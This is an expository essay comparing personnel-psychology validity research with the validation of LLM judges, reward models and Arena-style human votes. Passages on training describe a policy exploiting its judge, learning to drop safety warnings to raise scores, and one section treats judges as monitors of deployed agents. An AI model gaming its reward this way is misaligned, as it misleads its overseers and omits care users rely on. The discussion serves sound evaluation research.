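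The US Army's Project A, a large research programme of the 1980s, shows how much a validity estimate can depend on the criterion. Its researchers developed hands-on tests in which soldiers did set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer marked each step on a checklist. They also collected ratings from supervisors and peers. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* reports that general mental ability predicted soldiering proficiency at 0.65, but predicted a statistical factor drawn from the ratings at only 0.15. That factor represents what the ratings had in common as ratings, so 0.15 is not the correlation with any one supervisor's opinion. Random error alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap, because if the two criteria had differed only in reliability, the ratings factor would have had to be about a twentieth as reliable as the proficiency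 measure.

More likely, the criteria measured different things. Soldiers usually try hard when briefly observed, so a hands-on test mostly shows what they can do. Ratings also depend on how hard they work over several months. An army comparing a test of mental ability with a measure of diligence might well reach opposite conclusions about which is the better predictor, depending on the criterion it used.

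### How far the true validity can be from the estimate

A developer can calculate r1, the correlation between a judge's scores and the actual criterion, but not r2, the correlation between the actual criterion and the ultimate criterion, because nobody has measured the ultimate criterion. If the developer guesses r2, the two correlations together set limits on the judge's true validity.

To find the limits, one can split the judge's score into two parts, one that a straight-line prediction from the actual criterion accounts for and a remainder that it does not. The ultimate criterion splits in the same way. The two predictable parts contribute r1 × r2 to the correlation between the judge and the ultimate criterion. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − r1²) and √(1 − r2²), and the correlation between them could be anything from −1 to 1. The true validity therefore lies within

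r1r2 ± √((1 − r1²)(1 − r2²))

With r1 = 0.6 and r2 = 0.5, the range runs from −0.39 to 0.99. The judge could therefore be almost perfect or could tend to prefer the worse answer, even though both r1 and r2 would look respectable in a validation study.

The middle of the range, 0.30, is the true validity if the remainders are unrelated, but there is often reason to think they are related. In the medicines example, the votes that reversed the order have an r2 of 0.5. For judge 1, the limits are −0.59 and 0.99, and the true validity of 0.82 is near the top because the judge detects caution, which the votes omit. For judge 2, the limits are −0.09 and 0.91, and the true validity is 0.41. Someone who knew only r1 and r2 could not tell that judge 1 was better.

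The lower limit is above zero only if r1² + r2² is greater than 1. An r1 of 0.4 is good for a hiring test, but r2 would then have to exceed 0.92 for the arithmetic alone to guarantee that the test is useful. A supervisor's rating is unlikely to be that good. Employers who trust such tests are reasonably relying on an argument about why the test should predict good work.

An r1 larger than r2, as with 0.6 and 0.5, is also a warning sign. If everything in the criterion apart from the ultimate criterion were random error, even a perfect judge would correlate with the criterion at only 0.5. A judge that reaches 0.6 must share something else with the criterion, perhaps a preference for style or too much emphasis on correctness at the expense of caution.

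### The dispute over correcting for unreliability

An employer may want to know how good a test is, as well as which test is best. Psychologists often try to estimate how good it is by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the criterion's reliability, which reverses the attenuation formula. With a reliability of 0.52, this multiplies the correlation by 1.39, so an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.35.

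LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, attacked the practice of correcting validity estimates for an unreliable criterion. Earlier research had found that tests explained at most about 16 percent of the variance in job performance, whereas many recent studies credited a single predictor with between 16 and 36 percent. LeBreton and colleagues argued that much of this improvement came from the corrections and not from better science. Correcting for a reliability of 0.52 means dividing the validity coefficient by √0.52, which nearly doubles the share of variance that a test appears to explain. When they applied the usual corrections to several predictors at once, the combined share looked suspiciously large. They also thought researchers had stopped asking whether a criterion with such low reliability was acceptable at all.

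Sackett (2014), in *When and Why Correcting Validity Coefficients for Interrater Reliability Makes Sense*, and Viswesvaran, Ones and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement Error Obfuscates Scientific Knowledge*, among others, defended the correction. Shen and colleagues answered the main charges against it. They pointed out that other estimates of the reliability of ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.60, so 0.52 was not unusually low. They also showed that the correction does not affect an employer's choice between tests, since it multiplies every coefficient by the same number. The corrected figure can also be interpreted without the idea of a "true" rating, as the observed correlation's share of the highest correlation any test could reach. For example, an observed correlation of 0.25 is 35 percent of the maximum of 0.72.

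They replied to the objection about the suspiciously large total by saying that predictors overlap more than people expect. They cited a review of more than 200 meta-analyses in which the average correlation between variables was 0.27, so each new predictor adds less than its own correlation suggests. LeBreton and colleagues had also listed many other influences on performance, suggesting that the tests must leave more for these to explain. An employer probably can't know some of these influences, such as support from co-workers, when hiring.

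Shen and colleagues have the stronger argument about the arithmetic, and the disagreement is partly about what to predict. They accept that no correction is needed to predict the ratings a firm's current employees received, but one is needed to predict how supervisors in general would judge performance. Even then, the corrected figure describes what supervisors agree on, including any bias they share.

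The critics' worry is justified where the reliability is uncertain. The same observed correlation of 0.25 is corrected to 0.35 with a reliability of 0.52, 0.31 with 0.65, and 0.28 with 0.80. A reliability estimate from another setting may not apply at all. Gottfredson cites research in which supervisors used the same measure twice, once for research and once for real appraisals, and the two sets of scores were sometimes uncorrelated. In a 2023 article for practitioners, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recommend a local estimate where two qualified raters are available for each worker. They also warn that the lower of two reliability estimates gives the larger correction, and so the higher validity estimate, although a researcher may think it the cautious choice.

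### Corrections for range restriction

A validity estimate can also be too low because of who is in the sample, as probably happened with the combat pilots. Suppose that a company hires the half of its applicants with the highest test scores. The standard deviation of the scores among those hired is then only 0.60 of what it was among all applicants. If r is the correlation among all applicants and u is this ratio of standard deviations, the correlation among those hired is

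u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

A correlation of 0.50 among applicants falls to 0.33. The formula assumes that the same straight-line relation, with the same scatter around it, holds for the applicants the company rejected. If a developer releases only the drafts a judge scored in the top half, the correlation between the judge's scores and users' votes on those drafts will be similarly reduced.

The restriction is usually much milder if the company chose people by some other method. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, considered a company that hires the better half of its applicants by interview and later gives those hired a mental ability test for research. If interview and test scores correlate at 0.50, about the highest correlation they could find between two different hiring methods, the standard deviation of test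 scores among those hired is still 0.92 of its value among all applicants.

Psychologists had long overlooked what this meant for their summaries of the evidence. A *predictive study* tests applicants and measures their performance later, so researchers can estimate how much hiring narrowed the range of scores. A *concurrent study* tests current employees and usually has no applicant scores for comparison. Meta-analysts corrected every study using the average restriction from the predictive studies. But about 80 percent of the studies were concurrent, and in most of those the company had not used the test to hire anyone, so the range was usually only slightly restricted and the correction was too large.

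One meta-analysis of mental ability tests in Europe could estimate range restriction for only 20 of its 120 studies. Correcting all 120 for range restriction and unreliability raised the average validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 percent of the studies had tested current employees. The best-known American estimate, by the psychologist John Hunter in 1983, had a different flaw. Hunter had no applicants' scores, so he pooled employees from many jobs to stand in for them, and concluded that the standard deviation within a job was 0.67 of the standard deviation among applicants. In a later set of 264 comparable studies, the ratio was estimated at 0.94. Sackett and colleagues calculated that hiring by another method could produce a ratio as low as Hunter's only if that method correlated at about 0.90 with the test and the companies were extremely selective.

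Sackett and colleagues corrected for range restriction only where they had a sound basis for estimating it. For most methods, their validity estimates were 0.10 to 0.20 lower than the earlier ones. The table compares some of their estimates with those in Schmidt and Hunter's widely cited 1998 summary.

| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
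| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Newer data account for some of the changes. The estimates changed in order as well as size, and a correction for unreliability could not have changed the order. Each test has its own degree of range restriction, so misjudging it can favour one test over another. Shen and colleagues had noticed the same effect in LeBreton and colleagues' figures. Work samples ranked first before the corrections and structured interviews ranked first afterwards, entirely because of the corrections for range restriction.

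Critics replied that restriction can be substantial in concurrent studies too. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* argues that employers have long regarded mental ability as one of the best predictors of performance, so they may well have hired the employees in these studies partly for it. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but calculate that the effect becomes large only if the original hiring method correlated with the test at more than about 0.70 and the company hired no more than about a tenth of applicants. They consider it implausible that the average study met both conditions. It could happen at a firm that replaces its test with a similar one from another supplier and tries the new test on employees it hired with the old one. A developer who tries a new judge on outputs that a similar judge has already filtered would be in the same position.

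In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, a reply to these critics, Sackett and colleagues stress that they favour correction when the necessary information exists. Without it, they would rather accept a slightly low estimate than risk one that is far too high. That seems sensible for concurrent studies, although some of the revised figures are probably underestimates as a result.

The dispute about mental ability tests continues. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a corrected validity of 0.22 in studies from this century, while Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping the tests in use in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. The recent decline in validity, if it is real, doesn't have to mean that the tests have become worse. Sackett and colleagues relay a suggestion that the older studies came mostly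 from manufacturing, where good performance meant the quantity and quality of a person's own output. Employers now also expect people to work well in teams, and a mental ability test may predict teamwork less well.

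## What takes the place of job performance when a judge is validated?

An employer validating a hiring test knows roughly what the criterion should measure, because the people it hires will do a particular job. An AI judge may serve several different purposes, so a developer has to specify which one the judge is being validated for before looking for a criterion. Rains Wallace made a similar demand of personnel psychologists in his 1965 article "Criteria for What?", which echoed Jenkins's "Validity for What?". Gottfredson considers the question a useful guide because a measure of performance may suit one of an organization's purposes but not another.

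### Five uses of a judge

| Use | What the judge does | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Scores many outputs from each system | The system with the higher average really is better |
| Picking an answer | Scores several answers to one request so that the developer can deliver the top one | The chosen answer is better than a random choice, and ideally the best available |
| Supplying the training reward | Scores the policy's outputs while the policy learns | The policy is better after training, by some standard other than the judge's own score |
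| Gating a release | Passes or fails an output, or a whole system | Few bad ones pass and few good ones fail |
| Monitoring deployed agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) | Reads the record of an agent's actions and raises alarms | People learn of harmful actions in time, without more false alarms than they can check |

A validity coefficient fits some of these uses badly. If a judge gives every answer two points more than it deserves, its scores still correlate perfectly with quality, but as a gate it will pass answers that should fail. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a milder case. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew which points each one contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the judge's totals correlated at 0.92 with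 the correct ones, but nearly all its errors were lenient. It gave credit for 10.4 percent of the points that were missing and refused credit for only 0.1 percent of those that were present. A developer who wants a gate needs to know both error rates and can't get either from the correlation.

Agreement between judges can't replace them either. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes that agreement between raters, corrected for chance, should reach 0.80 when scores decide a release and 0.67 in exploratory work. These are reasonable minimums, but a panel of equally lenient judges would easily meet them.

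When the judge is a monitor, the correlation can instead understate how useful it is. Suppose 100 of an agent's million actions are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. More than 99 percent of its roughly 10,000 alarms are false, and the correlation between alarms and harm is only 0.09. But people who check every alarm will find 90 of the 100 harmful actions by reading about 1 percent of the record. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast they can read and how much harm the ten missed actions did.

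### Why evidence for one use may not support another

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether a judge that agrees well with reference scores overall is also good at picking answers. Landesberg used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI models' answers, and four answers to each request from versions of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Across all answers, these scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, which would be a very good result for a hiring test. But picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each request achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought.

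Some requests get good answers from almost every system and others get poor ones. A judge that detects this difference will have a respectable overall correlation with the correct scores, even if it can't tell which of two answers to the same request is better. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard question deserve 3 and 2. A judge that scores them 8, 9, 2 and 3 has a correlation of 0.95 with the correct scores but picks the worse answer both times. In Landesberg's data, differences between requests accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Among answers to the same request, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27.

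The scoring format also contributed to the poor result. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same request tied about two-thirds of the time. When it instead compared answers in pairs, on 7,000 pairs, it achieved 61 percent of the possible improvement, up from 21 percent. About 500 of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier. In a stricter test that used four answers and accounted for the amount of computation, pairwise comparison did worse than scoring.

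Bad answers can also make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four. The added answers raised the correlation by widening the range of quality, which is the reverse of range restriction. A developer who will use the judge only to choose between decent drafts should therefore validate it on decent drafts.

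The 21 percent figure applies to one judge and one way of scoring. Five judges that scored answers to the same 500 requests achieved between 19 and 69 percent, with GPT-5.2 the highest. Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only proxies for quality. Random error in them would lower the correlation within requests more than the overall correlation, because there is less real variation within a request, so some of the gap between the two correlations may come from the reference scores. Still, the overall correlation was higher for all five judges.

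Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be the right evidence for ranking whole systems. But a judge can agree with people overall and still differ widely from them on single answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites research on conversational systems in which automatic measures ranked the systems exactly as people did, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

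Success at picking answers doesn't guarantee a good training reward either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports results for eight strong reward models in both uses, and the two sets of results correlate at about 0.01. The reward model with the lowest accuracy on the benchmark itself, 55.5 percent, produced the best trained policy. However, the eight trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, so there was very little variation to predict, and some of it was probably luck.

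*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Better benchmarks may narrow it. *R-Align* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy in picking the right response only weakly predicted the quality of the policy trained with it. On one set of comparisons, a score that also took account of the judge's reasons correlated at 0.947 with the policies' performance. Both papers were promoting their own measures, so independent results would be more convincing.

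### Downstream measures on Thorndike's ladder

Whatever the judge is used for, the developer needs a downstream measure to check it against. Thorndike's distinction between immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria helps sort the common measures.

| Downstream measure | Level | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and labels | Immediate | Which response a person preferred, or what mark they gave it |
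| Checked answers | Immediate | Whether an output matched a known answer or passed a test |
| Quality of a policy trained with the judge | Intermediate | How well the policy performs after learning from the judge's scores |
| User behaviour | Intermediate | Whether people keep, edit, pay for or come back to what the system gives them |
| Effects in the world | Closest to ultimate | Whether the advice worked, for example whether the small business survived |

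These levels are approximate and depend on the purpose. If a user wants the answer to a sum, matching the answer key is nearly all that success requires. For a letter of condolence, even the recipient's reply may not show whether the letter succeeded, because the recipient may only be being polite.

The quality of a trained policy seems to be strong evidence about the judge because it shows what the judge actually produced, but any flaws in the votes, tests or other measures of that quality carry over to the result. *Personalized RewardBench* criticizes earlier studies for often relying on indirect proxies, including the verdicts of general-purpose AI judges. When a study relies on those verdicts, the validation of one judge depends on the validity of another.

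### When the judge helps to produce the outcome

An applicant's test score doesn't normally cause the performance it predicts. An employer who fears that it might can keep the scores secret, as the Army did with its stanines. A developer who trains or filters with a judge can't keep the scores from affecting the outputs, because the purpose of using the judge is to change the outputs.

Using a judge may make results worse. The National Research Council recounts a 1964 speech in which Wallace told his colleagues that they had convinced their clients, and even themselves, that selection methods were at worst neutral, and that they should at least show that their services did no harm. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of harm from a judge. A system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that was not given the material the answers had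 to respect. The system ended up performing worse than it had at the start on both question answering and instruction following. On instruction following, the loss grew with each round of revision and persisted with a judge from a second model family.

A policy in training can also exploit the judge, since it learns whatever raises the score. In the medicines example, judge 2 responds to correctness and attractive style but not to caution, so a policy trained with it may learn to drop a clumsy warning to make a paragraph smoother. If users like the style and don't notice the missing warning, their votes will rise with the judge's scores. The developer may then take the votes as confirmation that the judge works, even though both the judge and the users overlook missing warnings and training has made those omissions more common.

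The criterion becomes circular when the judge being validated also supplies it. Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this with document search systems entered in a 2024 contest at TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations. They reordered each system's list of documents using Umbrela, a tool in which a language model judges how relevant a document is. The reordering improved the results, as measured by human assessors' labels.

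But Umbrela was now a poor judge of the systems it had helped to build. It disagreed with the human assessors about which of two systems was better in 18 percent of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels. Systems with such similar scores are hard to rank, so some of the extra disagreement might have arisen even with an independent judge. But their similarity doesn't explain why Umbrela's scores were more than 0.2 higher than the human ones. Umbrela was assessing an order it had produced itself, so nearly perfect scores were to be expected.

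University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes how the same thing could happen across a whole field. Researchers first show that a judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then find that the judge improves their systems and build it in. The next generation of systems shares the judge's preferences, so the judge increasingly rewards systems for resembling it, and the earlier validation no longer applies. Switching to a panel of judges helps only temporarily, because developers can build the panel in too. The paper's remedy is to compare the judge with new human assessments of current systems in every cycle.

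The university also argues that human judgment, unlike a judge model, can't become a reusable component of a system. This is true of an assessor who hasn't read the outputs yet, but less true of human preferences in general. Developers train reward models on records of what people liked, and a policy can learn to produce outputs that people like for bad reasons as well as good ones. Fresh human assessments avoid circularity with the judge, but they aren't necessarily a sound criterion.

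Human assessors also fail to provide an independent criterion if they start from the judge's opinion. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) criticises the common practice of letting a model propose a verdict for a person to review. Dietz proposes that experts decide beforehand what information a good answer must contain, and that the model be used only to check whether each answer contains it. The experts then supply the criterion without knowing the predictor's score, as the Army's flying instructors did.

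### Two advantages over hiring research

A developer can compare judges by swapping one for another and holding everything else fixed. An employer has no close equivalent, because it can't hire the same people twice, once with each of two tests. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models in turn to train the same starting policy. The reward models' accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variance in the resulting policies' performance, while their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60 percent.

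An experiment like this avoids much of the guesswork in hiring research because the 17 policies began as the same model, whereas employees may differ in education or sales territory. Training results vary by chance, so one run with each judge isn't conclusive, and repeating the runs costs money. The experiment shows only which judge leads to better results on the chosen measure. If that measure ignores caution, the experiment will reliably pick the judge that does best on everything else, whether or not that judge leads to a cautious policy.

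The other advantage is that AI judges can rescore the same outputs cheaply. A developer can have ten judges score every output and directly measure how generous each one is, which is rarely possible with supervisors. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that systematic differences between judges dominated the variance in benchmark scores. Random noise decreased as the tested models became more capable, but the differences between judges did not. Rotating the judges across the outputs cancelled their average differences at the same cost per item as using a single judge, though rotation can't cancel a bias that all the judges share.

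Easy rescoring also helps with range restriction. The Army could learn how low scorers would do only by sending them to flying school. A developer can collect votes on a random sample of the drafts that a judge rejected, which usually does little harm unless a bad draft might hurt the person who reads it. Although the judge's scores are easy to get, a good criterion for the same outputs may still take an expert an afternoon to produce or require waiting a year.

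### Is this just Goodhart's law?

If the problem is that policies learn to get high scores from their judges, AI developers may object that Goodhart's law already covers it and that the vocabulary of personnel psychology adds little. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Dietz and colleagues include it in their catalogue of recurring ways that evaluation with language models can fail.

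But deficiency and contamination can be present before anyone optimises anything. Graduation from flying school left out combat performance whether or not any cadet tried to game the tests. In SIOP's example, a supervisor who has seen the employee's test score can contaminate a rating without pursuing any target. Landesberg's judge stayed fixed, and no model learned from its scores. Picking the top answer is a mild form of optimisation, but the correlation within requests was already weak before Landesberg picked any answers.

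The objection is right that optimisation often makes such flaws much more harmful. Personnel psychologists recognised a similar problem. Gottfredson's list of things to compare when choosing a criterion includes "susceptibility to compromise", a change in a measure's quality with extensive use. But Goodhart's law and a flawed criterion need different remedies. A developer worried about Goodhart's law can train the policy for less time, replace the judge regularly or keep a second judge in reserve. None of these will help if the votes used to validate every judge come from people who don't notice that a warning is missing.

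## What is wrong with human votes and ratings as the criterion?

Human votes and ratings serve as the criterion for AI judges, as supervisors' ratings do for hiring tests. Both are inexpensive and have broad coverage. The public votes on leaderboards, paid crowd workers label outputs, and experts rate them. But a vote, like a Navy pilot's choice of wingman, is only an opinion about quality.

### How votes become a ranking

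The best-known source of votes is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor writes a request, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the voter. It also assigns models to requests at random, so no model consistently gets more favorable requests, the way a salesperson can benefit from a rich territory.

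Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, the chance that A wins a vote against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A should win 64 percent of the votes between them. If B also leads model C by 100 points, A should beat C 76 percent of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

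Scoring models from votes assumes that one number can describe each model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so those details decide the vote. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order, so the flaw matters mainly to developers measuring how much better a new version is than the last one.

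### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to prefer long answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard inside the company's own chat application. Answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than their rivals won 20 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, possibly because the wait suggested careful thought. Arena found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time.

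A longer answer may also be a better one, so these figures don't show that voters are making a mistake. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) tried to separate the effects of accuracy and style on about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, using an AI model to score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. When two answers were otherwise equal, one that was a standard deviation longer won 60 percent of the time. An answer with a perfect accuracy score beat one that scored 7 only 57 percent of the time. Errors in the AI model's scores probably make accuracy look less important than it is, though a second model put 81 percent of the answers in the same broad accuracy band (low, middling or high).

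In 2024 Arena's operators began to adjust for style. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer than the rival's, the calculation attributes some of those wins to length and lowers the model's score. Length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold type. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

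Style is also associated with winning on a leaderboard run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on French answers. After controlling for which model wrote the answer and for other measured features, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and a one-standard-deviation increase in length with 8 percent higher odds. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live website in July 2026, turning on the site's own style adjustment raised GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

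Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the unadjusted one. For 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results, the unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference well within chance, and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. Clear headings may help a reader, and a longer answer may be more complete. Removing the effect of these features removes some contamination, but it may also remove part of what people rightly want, which would make the criterion deficient. To tell how much of each is removed, researchers would have to vary the layout of an answer while keeping its content the same.

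Better instructions to voters might help more than adjusting their votes afterwards. *SocialArena* (2026) gave its annotators detailed criteria and made them justify every preference, and the longer answer won only 51 percent of the time. However, the answers were short role-play replies with a median length difference of three tokens, so length had little chance to affect the votes.

As in the medicines example, a judge that shares the voters' taste for long, cheerful answers will look more valid than it is. The leaderboard's adjustment offers limited protection because it corrects only the scores of whole models. A developer who checks the judge answer by answer is still using the original votes.

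### Testing in private and publishing the best

Developers can also influence the votes by choosing what to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

Every score contains some random error, so the best of many scores is usually too high. Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models as a test. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the scores' margins of error overlap, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains from the error.

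Arena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how much a developer gains by testing several versions. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation in which testing ten versions added about 100 points, but elsewhere their paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differ. It estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that the gain disappears as new users vote.

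Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little to the best score. The margins of error for Cohere's two copies imply a standard error of about 10 points. If 27 identical versions had errors of that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average, which corresponds to winning 53 percent of votes instead of 50.

But real versions are not identical, and a developer who tests 27 of them will find the one that voters like most. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help companies identify their best models, but votes can do that only if they are a sound criterion. If voters overrate emoji and enthusiasm, private testing helps a company find the version with the most of both. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered seems to be an example. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, reported that when asked what time it was, the model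 replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emoji. The model dropped in the ranking when Arena adjusted for style, tone and emoji.

The independent commentator Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies did not address developers quietly dropping their weaker scores. Arena later said it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. New votes remove the effect of luck, but they come from the same kind of voter, so they can't correct for developers choosing a version to suit that voter's tastes.

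Singh and colleagues also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark drawn from Arena requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Gains on other tasks were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that developers can train a model to score well with an AI judge than that they can train it to win human votes.

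### What voters can't see

People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the reply is correct. In one of Surge AI's examples, the winning answer to a question about *The Wizard of Oz* misreported what Dorothy says. The operators of the French leaderboard also acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that people may vote without reading both answers carefully.

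Voters also decide before they can know how well a response works. In the French data, 89 percent of votes came after a single exchange, so people were judging recipes they had not cooked and advice they had not followed. Style seems to matter less in longer conversations. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 16 percent higher odds of winning after one exchange, but only 3 percent after several. This may be because longer use reveals more of the substance, or because people who continue a conversation differ from those who stop.

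A vote reflects harm to other people only if the voter cares about it. Someone who asks for a convincing fake review of a rival's restaurant may be delighted with the result, but the restaurant owner and the misled customers don't get a vote. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that preference rankings reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce correctness, honesty or safety.

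An expert can catch some of what the public misses. When Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes, its staff disagreed with 52 percent of them, but the company has a commercial interest in showing that public votes are unreliable. Two careful experts would also disagree with each other on some of those answers, as two supervisors do about the same worker, so only the disagreement beyond that level would count against the public. An expert's opinion should normally prevail over a voter's on a medical question, but the person who asked for a birthday poem may well be the better judge of whether it is charming. Neither an expert nor a voter who reads business advice on the day it is written knows whether the business will survive.

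### Vague instructions and forced choices

Crowd workers' labels can be hard to interpret even when the workers are careful. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that researchers validate AI judges against human ratings without asking what those ratings measure. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries. The original annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each for fluency from 1 to 5. Later researchers asked AI judges to rate summaries from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or to choose between two. One study gave the judge no definition of fluency, and another used its own. When such a judge's ratings correlate poorly with the human ratings, the cause may be the judge, the human ratings, or the difference in instructions.

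Another problem arises when a question has more than one defensible answer but the rating form allows only one. Suppose a company wants a judge to block any comment that a reasonable person could call toxic. Of 100 comments, 60 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly toxic, and 30 are sarcastic enough that either label is defensible. Human raters who must answer yes or no give the 30 sarcastic comments the benefit of the doubt and label them "not toxic".

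One judge detects the sarcasm and labels doubtful cases "toxic", so it agrees with the human labels on 70 comments. Another judge detects none of it and agrees on all 100. A developer who chooses by agreement will pick the second judge, which lets through 30 comments that the company wanted to block.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how much damage this does. They asked commercial language models to judge texts for properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. Each model answered once by picking a single label and once by picking every label it judged reasonable. They then took the judge that agreed best with people's single labels and compared it with the judge that did best at a practical task, such as filtering out bad texts or estimating how common they were.

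In the first version of the paper, which used five models and one set of online comments, standard validation selected a judge that performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by the researchers' method. In the latest version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, the selected judge performed up to 31 percent worse. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one measure of agreement when judging the fluency of SummEval summaries. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

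These losses depend partly on how often Guerdan and colleagues assumed that someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They had to assume a rate because the existing datasets recorded only one label from each person. They repeated the analysis for a range of rates, and the loss grew as the assumed rate rose. The 31 percent is therefore an estimate of how large the loss can get, and a typical loss may be much smaller.

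The remedies take little effort. Developers can add a clearly defined "maybe" to the form, or let raters tick every answer they find reasonable. If a developer already has thousands of single labels, asking people to answer about 100 items both ways worked nearly as well in the experiments as having complete information.

### Annotators who have seen the judge's verdict

An annotator who corrects an AI system's draft label is in the same position as a supervisor who rates an employee after seeing the employee's test score. If the draft comes from the judge being tested, or from a similar model, it can raise agreement between annotators and the judge without making the labels any better.

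Suppose a judge and an annotator each label answers as acceptable or not, each is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64 percent of the answers and both are wrong on 4 percent, so they agree on 68 percent. The judge is right on half of the remaining 32 percent, and the annotator is right on the other half.

Now suppose the annotator sees the judge's label first and switches to it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed, regardless of who is right. Agreement rises from 68 to 84 percent. But the annotator drops as many correct labels as incorrect ones, so the annotator's labels are still only 80 percent accurate. Anyone who treated these labels as the truth would now overrate the judge, which is right 80 percent of the time but appears to be right 84 percent.

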